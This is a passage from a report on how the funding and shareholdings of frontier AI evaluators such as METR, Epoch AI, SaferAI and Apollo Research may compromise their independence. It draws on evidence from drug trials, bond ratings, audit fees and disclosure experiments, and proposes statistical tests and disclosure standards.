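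Anthropic may also become a large donor itself. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it is committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Those shares are worth about $75 billion at the offering's valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the board can add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits, and lists help for workers affected by AI as one possible use. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so any grant from it to an evaluator would be money from the assessed firm, and the fraction in the formula would be 100%.

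### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

Bass argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because Good Ventures' Anthropic stock ultimately funds METR's work, and concludes that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR refuses company money, which rebuts the payroll claim if its free tokens are set aside, but doesn't address donors who own shares.

Bass's argument has a problem at the first step upstream, from METR to its donors. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others", so their absence alone is weak evidence that they don't fund it. The newsletter says that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR has since deliberately moved away from that source. Readers can search Coefficient's grants database for a more recent grant to METR.

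Several of the names METR does give need tracing:

- **Pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden.** Their contributors could include Anthropic staff, Moskovitz and Tuna, or nobody connected with AI. METR's ban on gifts from AI company staff extends to gifts made at their direction, but someone who pays into a pooled fund doesn't choose the recipient.
- **Recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.** If Tallinn paid for them, some of the money may come from Anthropic shares.
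- **Individuals from Jane Street.** Their wealth comes from a trading firm, whose own investments in AI are worth checking.
- **Schmidt Sciences.** Its founders are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Any Alphabet shares they own matter more for METR's work on Google DeepMind than for its work on Anthropic.

Without knowing how much these supporters gave, nobody outside METR can calculate its look-through share. A deliberately pessimistic guess is that pooled and recommended funds provided 30% of METR's income and that half of the funds' money depended on Anthropic shares. The look-through share would then be 15%, excluding free tokens. If the share price halved, METR would lose at most about 7.5% of its income, which would be unpleasant but survivable.

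Bass also says the organisations funding METR would "go under" if Anthropic failed. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion and was giving away $377 million a year before its founders moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit, so it could carry on without the stock. Pew, Packard and the Audacious Project's donors also have other sources of wealth.

The public record doesn't support the claim that METR depends on Anthropic's share price, but it doesn't rule out that some of METR's money comes from Anthropic shares. METR could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing how much it receives from each pooled or recommended fund, and asking those funds what fraction of their money comes from people who work at AI companies or own large stakes in them. Critics worried about this funding route have more reason to examine Epoch, FAR.AI and Redwood, which have all received large grants from Coefficient.

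### Epoch's own AI shares

An evaluator can also own AI shares itself. Epoch AI says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says any gains would give it more to spend "in scenarios when our work matters most". This makes financial sense because, if AI advances very quickly, AI shares will probably rise just as Epoch needs more staff and computing to keep up.

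The drawback is that investors follow the subjects Epoch studies, so its research could affect the value of its own investments. A report that demand for AI chips was about to collapse would hurt a chip company's shareholders, including Epoch if it owned the stock. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they are evaluating, and Epoch could fall short of that standard for any listed company whose models it assesses.

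Epoch deserves credit for disclosing that it invests in companies, but it doesn't say which ones or how much, so readers can't judge the size of the conflict of interest. If an evaluator had $10 million in reserves and held 5% of it in one company's shares, a report that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the evaluator $50,000, too little to worry about much. If it held half its reserves in that company, the same drop would cost it $500,000, enough to pay several researchers.

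The look-through share should include gains on investments in an AI company as income tied to that company. An evaluator that sold none of its investments this year may still lose a lot if the company's value falls, so its holdings should be listed separately.

### Bak-Coleman's critique and the replies

Bak-Coleman objects to the overall structure rather than to any one grant. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

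Bak-Coleman judges this structure by how independent it looks, using a test from METR's own conflict policy. The test is whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the organisations that inspected them. Most people would surely be suspicious, even if the inspectors were honest.

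The comparison is persuasive about appearances, which already seem to matter. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives regard existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. But the comparison fits some evaluators much better than others. Coefficient's main donors made their fortune at Facebook and began giving it away a decade before Anthropic existed. The argument is also about structure, so it would apply equally to evaluators whose findings were all correct. It can justify asking for stronger safeguards, but readers can't use it to decide which reports to distrust.

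Bak-Coleman expects people to point out that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Moskovitz and Tuna did so, which removes their personal motive to protect the share price. The charity still has a motive to protect it, because a higher price means more money for the causes its donors care about. As long as the charity is unnamed, outsiders also can't tell whether it funds any evaluators.

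Another reply is that grantmakers have rules on conflicts of interest. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, staff who investigate grants must list relevant financial interests and close relationships, including friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can recommend disclosing a conflict to the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusing the staff member. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* goes too far in claiming that no mechanism exists to keep Karnofsky's job at Anthropic from influencing grants, since a grant investigator whom Karnofsky had mentored should have to disclose that. But the public summary of the policy covers only the interests of staff, not cases where a grantee's findings would raise or lower the value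 of the main donor's charitable assets.

The best-supported reply is that these donors want strict oversight. Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Berger told Smith that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an acrimonious split with the safety movement has also cost Anthropic allies who helped to build it.

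All this makes it less likely that Coefficient's donors want evaluators to go easy on Anthropic, but it doesn't make them neutral. Donors who think AI is moving too fast may prefer evaluators who agree, and those evaluators may be too ready to find danger. A donor who wants the whole industry to slow down may also still trust Anthropic more than OpenAI. A public statement can't rule out that preference, but comparing how the donor's grantees treat the two companies might reveal it.

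## Testing whether funding has changed the findings

Tracing an evaluator's funding shows who could pressure it, but not whether the funding changed its findings. Testing that directly would require comparing the evaluator's report with the one it would have written under different funding, which doesn't exist. Researchers in medicine and finance have found substitutes for the missing report, and AI researchers could use their methods.

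### What influence would look like

A sponsor can affect a study long before anyone writes the conclusion. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways sponsors can do this, including the framing of questions, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin". In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers largely control the equivalent steps in evaluation, including what gets tested, who tests it and what becomes public.

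| Form of influence | Evidence for it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Softer conclusions | Two evaluators see the same results, and the one with ties to the firm describes them more kindly | The two have different standards |
| Unpublished results | Tests that never appeared were mostly unfavourable | The tests had technical faults |
| Avoided topics | Evaluators with ties to the firm rarely study a subject that others do | They lack the expertise or access |
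| Lenient evaluators chosen | The firm's choices had been kinder in earlier work than the evaluators it passed over | The firm chose the most experienced |

Unpublished results are especially hard to find. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, so others can notice when results never appear, but AI evaluators have no established equivalent. METR has admitted that it dropped some unflattering claims, but such disclosures are rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. None commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish without interference, though a company can still promise this in a contract.

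The nearest evidence on whether funding leads researchers to avoid certain topics comes from studies of social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published research it examined had ties to industry. These ties were unusually common in work on how misinformation spreads, which tended towards experiments on people sharing false headlines. Comparatively independent work paid more attention to the structure and dynamics of networks. One would expect this pattern if company money shifted attention from the platforms to their users, but the researchers say they can't show that it did.

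### Why one report proves little

Suppose an honest evaluator would reach a favourable conclusion for 60% of models, and one swayed by its funder would do so for 80%. If a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely, one favourable report raises the chance that the evaluator is swayed from 50% to only 57%, which is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6). Ten independent reports from the same evaluator, eight of them favourable, would raise it only to 71%.

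A single harsh report would lower the chance from 50% to 33%. So a harsh report is more informative than a mild one in this example, but it is far from enough to clear the evaluator. The first draft may have been harsher, or the evaluator may have been strict about small faults and lenient about the one that could delay a release. A mild report may also be accurate, because some models are safer than others.

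### Drug and device studies

Medicine has the most evidence on sponsorship. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

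The ratios below show how often something happened in sponsored studies relative to the others, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

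If 60% of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of the sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for conclusions.

Part of the gap could arise without bias, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of the drugs it expects to work, and better drugs should produce better results. But that doesn't explain the last row of the table, because a better drug shouldn't make the conclusions match the results less often.

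The usual quality checks did not reveal the problem. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said researchers had "no validated way" to detect such biases, according to the University of Sydney (2017). An AI evaluator could likewise pass a checklist of good methods and still favour its funder.

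Narrower studies give less clear results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Every trial in that comparison had some industry funding, so the gap can't show what fully independent researchers would have found. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reported that, in surgery, five of eleven studies found a significant link between sponsorship and positive results. Nine of the eleven hadn't searched for trials systematically, which may be why their results differ.

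The drug studies all concern direct payment, and manufacturers ran some of the sponsored studies themselves. The closest match in AI is a company testing its own model. An outside evaluator working for a fee is a looser match, and I would expect bias in a similar direction there, but not necessarily of the same size. The studies provide very little evidence about grants from a foundation that owns AI shares.

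### Bond ratings

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

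While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This increase saved the typical borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

The design addresses most of the obvious objections. If the economy had made all bonds safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the borrower had more at stake. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. The study can't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

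The bond-rating evidence also concerns direct payment, but it applies to AI better than the drug evidence does because the raters were outside firms that judged someone else's product and wanted repeat business. A careless rater can eventually be found out, since bonds either default or don't, but an evaluator's claim that a model poses little catastrophic risk may never be tested that way.

Taking money from someone other than the assessed firm doesn't remove the risk of bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. This suits investors who want those bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones costly to hold. An AI evaluator funded by people worried about AI could similarly favour their view, and a test only for leniency towards AI firms would miss that bias.

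Moody's also provides evidence on indirect influence, through a rater's shareholders. After it listed on the stock market in 2000, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that from 2001 to 2010 Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which those two investors had important stakes more favorably than S&P did. The gap grew with the size of the stake and how long they had held it.

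Berkshire's position resembles that of a foundation that funds an evaluator while holding shares in an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because Berkshire owned part of Moody's, whereas a donor doesn't own a nonprofit. But a donor who provides most of an evaluator's income may have more power over it than a minority shareholder would. The finding makes this indirect route of influence plausible enough to test, but the size of the effect can't be carried over to Epoch or FAR.AI.

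### Auditors' consulting fees

Accounting firms used to earn large sums by selling consulting to the companies whose books they audited. This indirect funding is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator's income from selling software or advice to a developer it tests.

The studies conflict. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies buying relatively more consulting from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, and made larger accounting adjustments of the kind that depend on managers' judgement. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) re-examined the question and found that the result depended on how researchers measured the fees and adjustments. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond,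 Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link, among companies in financial distress, between consulting fees and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail.

None of these researchers could observe audit quality directly, so each used a proxy, and the answer depended on which proxy they chose. Anyone studying AI evaluators will face the same difficulty. They would be wise to choose the measure before seeing the results, and to prefer one close to the evaluator's actual judgement, such as whether it accepted a company's argument that its model was safe.

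### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI looks like a useful AI case. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funds it, and it has lowered Anthropic's rating anyway.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $311,000 from Tallinn for SaferAI's general support, including a $111,000 matching pledge that depends on donations from others. (The same list includes the $548,000 for METR that Longterm Wiki could only partly confirm, $428,000 of it as a matching pledge.) SaferAI says on its Manifund page that it has several institutional and private funders and can't publish a detailed list. So Tallinn does fund SaferAI, and the newsletter may be right to call him the "primary funder", but the grant alone doesn't establish that.

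Anthropic's ratings did fall. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports three downgrades, but the scores it gives show only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to about 1.7. The third may be a drop of one percentage point. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), and Stelling and colleagues later gave it 34%, which is 1.7 out of 5.

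SaferAI also changed what it was rating. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research. By July 2025 it was scoring only the companies' safety frameworks, against 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. A company that publishes a lot of research could lose points from that change alone. But Meta's score rose under the new method, from 14% to 22%.

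Even a like-for-like fall in Anthropic's score wouldn't show that the funding had no effect, because the score might have fallen further without it. Anthropic also leads OpenAI by only 34% to 33%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, marking Anthropic down from 75% to 50% on three of them would lower its overall score by slightly more than a percentage point.

Comparing SaferAI with other raters doesn't help much. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July 2025, with grades of C+ and C. An "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin lets the institute work independently, according to *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns*. But Tallinn co-founded the institute, as SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) records. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, appears on the fund's 2025 list with a recommended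 $371,000 from Tallinn. Because all three raters have some connection to the same Anthropic investor, their agreement can't rule out a shared bias.

A more promising test concerns G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked it third of the twelve, with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's involvement and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Outsiders could remove the company names, ask people with no ties to SaferAI to score the same passages, and see whether G42's score drops more than the others. The same method would test Anthropic's score.

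### How many reports a study would need

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of AI evaluations by who funded the evaluator. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, compared AI papers by funding, but looked at citations. It found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another, which is not direct evidence that they reach more favorable conclusions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared evaluations by who did the testing rather than who paid for it. According to the abstract on MCML's site, it found outside evaluations broader and more rigorous than companies' own reporting on subjects such as bias and harmful content.

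A simple study would sort reports into two groups by funding and compare the share with favourable conclusions. Suppose the true shares are 60% and 80%, roughly the gap that the Cochrane ratio implies. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of reports needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

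The first bracket comes from the chosen error rate and power, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap between the two rates. More exact formulas give slightly higher answers, so about 80 reports in each group is a reasonable target. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 60% to 70%, would take about 350 in each group.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found about 166 non-internal evaluations in system cards, which is too few to detect the larger effect. That number just meets the formula's minimum, but the formula assumes that every report is independent. The same few organisations wrote many of the reports, so ten from one strict evaluator are mostly evidence about that evaluator.

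Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of reports by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of reports per evaluator and ρ measures how alike one evaluator's reports are, from 0 (no more alike than reports from different evaluators) to 1 (identical). With 160 reports from 16 evaluators and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 160 reports carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. A study that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 80%, so failing to detect it would not show that funding had no effect.

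The system cards have other defects as a sample. Companies decide which outside tests to mention, so the least flattering may be missing. Many entries are benchmark scores with no conclusion to classify as favourable or unfavourable. Funding records are also incomplete, and an evaluator with no disclosed company money may still have received some. To deal with this problem, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a study of reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, repeated its analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding source. It also examined sponsorship separately from the review authors' own financial ties, a distinction worth copying for evaluators whose staff own AI shares.

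### Better tests

Two evaluators with different funding could judge the same evidence. If they see the same model, documents and interviews, a difference between their verdicts can't come from the evidence. It could still come from temperament, so both should also judge a second company that funds neither of them. In this invented example, higher scores are more favourable:

| Company judged | Evaluator A, funded partly by firm X | Evaluator B, no ties to either firm | A minus B |
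|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Firm Y | 66 | 62 | 4 |

Evaluator A is four points more lenient toward firm Y, which gives it nothing, so four of the ten points for firm X probably reflect A's general leniency. Funding might explain the other six. The Moody's studies make the same comparison, using bonds whose issuers had no special tie to the agency where this example uses firm Y.

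One such comparison could be a fluke. If the six-point gap typically varied by 12 points from one pair of companies' reports to the next, detecting it with the usual error rate and power would take a little over 30 pairs. That is a lot of work, but it would show whether a particular evaluator favours a particular funder, which is what readers usually want to know. The evaluators would have to work separately and record their scores before comparing them. Ideally, someone other than the companies would assign the evaluators at random, as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

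Researchers could also test whether an evaluator's findings change when its funding does. Some evaluators will probably receive much larger gifts once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares in spring 2027. Researchers could score those evaluators' reports from before and after the gifts, and compare them with reports from evaluators that refuse such gifts, much as S&P was compared with Moody's. They should write down the scoring rules now, before anyone knows who will receive the money.

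Neither design shows which evaluator is right. To test that, the organisers could plant known faults in a mock risk report, or train a small model to misbehave in a particular way, and record how many faults each evaluator finds and how serious it says they are. Evaluators would need to agree to this in advance without knowing which assignment was the test. If some of the mock reports contained no serious faults, the test could also catch evaluators that exaggerate.

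A cheaper test needs no cooperation from the evaluator or the companies it assesses. Researchers could give several experts the evaluator's published results, without its conclusions or any sign of who funded it, and ask them to write their own conclusions. If the evaluator's conclusions are regularly milder than the experts' for companies that support it, but not for other companies, that is evidence of spin, the same kind of mismatch between results and conclusions that Cochrane found. This method covers only published results, so it can't detect tests that a company cancelled or results that nobody released.

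## Deciding what an evaluator should disclose

Often only the evaluator can supply the facts needed to trace its funding or test whether that funding has affected its findings. Some of these facts, such as its income for the year and its funders' interests, belong on its website. Each report also needs its own disclosure statement, because many readers will see only the report and a company's rights over the text can change from one assessment to the next.

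### What to publish

| Subject | On the website, updated yearly | In each report |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Name, amount, date, period and purpose of each large gift; the person behind any donor-advised fund | Who paid for this assessment |
| Contracts with AI companies | Customer, work, amount or share of income, owner of the results | The assessed firm's share of the evaluator's income over the past year |
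| In-kind support | Tokens, computing and space at list price; unpriced access, with dates | What the firm supplied for this assessment |
| AI holdings | Funders' known stakes in AI companies; the evaluator's own investments | Any known stake in the assessed firm |
| Staff interests | Rules on shares, past jobs and relationships; number of staff affected | Interests of the people who did the work; any recusals |
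| Control of the text | Standard contract terms | Who could review, redact, edit or veto it |
| Missing material | Number of assessments that a company blocked or left | What the firm cut, whether a finding depended on it, and any work the firm refused or stopped |

The last row needs an entry on the website because a vetoed report never appears, so a statement inside it can't warn anyone.

An evaluator will not always know what shares its funders own, but it can ask them and publish the result, even if that is only "we asked in March and the foundation declined to answer". This is more useful than a blank, which could mean that the foundation owns nothing or that nobody asked. For the same reason, it is worth writing "none" when a funder says it owns no shares.

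Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that they disclose any indirect conflicts, such as shares held through an index fund. They recommend that everyone else on the audit disclose any equity they hold. The evaluator can protect its employees' privacy by publishing a summary, such as "two of five assessors own shares through index funds", instead of names and amounts.

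If a contract forbids an evaluator to reveal a fee, the evaluator can publish a range, such as "between 10% and 15% of our income". These boundaries are useful because other professions commonly treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers, but readers who know the share can apply their own limit.

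### How three evaluators do it

Epoch AI often gives the purpose of donations of $70,000 or more, as well as the date and amount. For example, it lists $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres. It names the individual donors behind three gifts from donor-advised funds. It discloses less about its work for companies, which it lists without amounts and generally only above $30,000, but it promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

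These thresholds suit an organisation of Epoch's size. A $70,000 gift would be 0.3% of the donations Epoch has listed for 2026, but 14% of the income of an evaluator with $500,000 a year. A small evaluator should therefore use a percentage, perhaps 1% of income, and apply it to the total from each source. Otherwise four $25,000 contracts with one company could all stay off the list. An evaluator should disclose every payment from a company whose models it tests, since there will seldom be many.

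METR publishes far more about control of its reports than about money. According to METR (2026), its confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as unreleased models. But its recent assessments open with a redaction summary that explains what the company had the right to remove and whether METR's conclusions depended on anything removed.

The practice grew out of reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, in which METR judged the company's cuts as well as its arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four tests:

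- **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** do its public reasons fit what it removed?
- **Balance:** do its interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** do the cuts affect any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about differences between its models, and Anthropic added details to the public version. So a reviewer who examines redactions can sometimes get more information published. But when Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment relied on, METR could publish the questions but not the answers.

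METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests to five cuts. METR mostly accepted them, but thought one needed a more accurate label and that Anthropic could have released part of another passage with little harm. METR also disclosed that it had reworded one of its minor criticisms because the original revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. This is a good disclosure because a reader learns the subject of the change, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusions without learning the confidential details.

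The same review contains no statement about METR's funding or its reviewers' ties to Anthropic. METR now promises to disclose unresolved conflicts in its assessments, and it did so for the team member who had discussed a job at Anthropic. But when a report doesn't mention conflicts, readers can't tell whether METR checked and found none.

A redaction summary also depends on what the evaluator considers important. According to the summary for the Frontier Risk Report, no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted. A footnote adds that companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but that METR hadn't thought them important enough to mention individually. A report can therefore have many redactions even if its summary accurately says that none were important. The summary would be harder to misread if it also gave the number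 of redactions and briefly described the subject of each.

Apollo Research publishes little about its income, but the outline of its conflict policy includes some firm, sensible rules. Apollo won't take grants or investments from an organisation it evaluates, or expects to evaluate, outside the contract for that work. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation from that evaluation. The policy page doesn't say who Apollo's clients are, what share of its revenue they provide, or how large a shareholding counts as a financial interest, so readers can't check how much the rules matter in practice.

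Apollo has reason to withhold a client list with prices, because it is now a company and the list would help its competitors. It has also been unusually open in another way, securing the right to describe its working conditions at OpenAI and then using it. Apollo could publish a range for each AI company's share of its revenue, which would reveal little to rivals and answer the main question about its independence.

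### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. But it can backfire. In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), advisers whose conflict was disclosed gave worse advice, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

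The researchers had 147 students play one of two roles. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators advised by the second group saw a note in large type disclosing that incentive.

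Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports the full results and a second experiment, in which 261 people worked in pairs to guess the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. This time advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The table shows the results for advisers who gained from high guesses.

| Average | Jars, conflict hidden | Jars, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
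|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | $18.16 | $18.16 | $190,384 | $190,384 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $20.16 | $24.16 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's discount | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's guess | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In the house experiment, disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $19,000, but estimators discounted them by only about $14,000 more. Estimators who received the disclosure earned over a third less than those who did not.

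The jar experiment gives less clear evidence. After disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, because students tended to undervalue the coins and the inflated advice raised their guesses. But the typical error in individual guesses rose from $5.14 to $6.69. The increase in discounting was not statistically significant. The house experiment avoids both problems, although the rise in its average guess could also be due to chance.

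Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. They may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The second, which psychologists call moral licensing, is the bigger worry for AI evaluators. An organisation that has disclosed a conflict on page one may feel it has done its duty and try less hard to remove it.

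#### Later studies

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found evidence for both explanations. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. For AI, that means printing a conflicted evaluator's finding next to one from an evaluator without the conflict, where such a finding exists.

Advisers in these experiments couldn't refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, and found that the prospect of disclosure led them to avoid conflicts so that they would have nothing to disclose. This is the most encouraging result for evaluators, who can often turn down a gift or a contract. It also suggests publishing the disclosure rules before any money is offered.

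Reputation might help too, since evaluators sign their reports and want their next ones to be believed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second point doesn't carry over easily to AI, because evaluators may compete by being agreeable if the assessed firm is the client.

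*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the disagreement among these experiments. Some researchers found that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. An AI evaluator's bias would more likely be unconscious, and a reader who trusts its honesty may see no need to discount its findings.

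None of these experiments tested long technical reports or expert readers. Cain expects disclosure to work better for people who know how much to discount what they're told, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies. A regulator who reads twenty evaluations a year might learn to do that, but a member of the public who reads one probably won't.

### What happened when drug companies' payments became public

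The Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug and device companies to report what they give to US doctors, originally including gifts as small as $10. Since 2014 the government has published the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Companies still report billions of dollars in payments a year, so disclosure has not ended the practice.

Few patients used the information. Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed Americans as the database opened (*Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments*, 2017). Of the patients whose doctors the researchers could identify, 65% had recently seen one who took industry money, but only 5% of all respondents knew whether their own doctor did. A later paper by the same lead researcher, *Effect of the Public Disclosure of Industry Payments Information on Patients* (2019), found that more people had learned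 that the records were public, but the share who knew about their own doctor had not risen significantly.

*US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), by largely the same team, still linked the database to lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew those doctors had received payments. Honest evaluators could lose trust in the same way if other evaluators' disclosures make readers suspicious of the whole field.

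There is some evidence that doctors changed their behaviour. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) studied an earlier disclosure law in Massachusetts by comparing doctors near the state's borders with those just across them. Prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug it examined, and the paper suggests that doctors had begun to watch themselves more carefully. But Massachusetts also restricted gifts to doctors at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

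In the American system, the payer reports payments, so a doctor can't hide one by leaving it off a web page. AI evaluation has no equivalent. If AI companies published what they gave each evaluator, including free tokens, readers could compare those figures with the evaluator's own disclosures and investigate any differences.

### Why evaluators should disclose anyway

This evidence is a poor argument for secrecy. The experiments measured whether a warning helps the person who receives the advice, but disclosure also lets other people investigate. We know that Coefficient Giving provided 96% of Epoch's donations only because Epoch published the amounts. Nobody outside METR can do the same calculation for METR. Researchers also need these amounts to test whether funding affects findings, and a journalist or rival evaluator who finds a problem can tell readers who would never have looked at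 a funding page.

Withholding information can also damage trust in an evaluator, as Epoch's late disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath did. If Epoch had named its sponsor from the start, critics might still have objected to the contract, but they could not have accused Epoch of hiding it.

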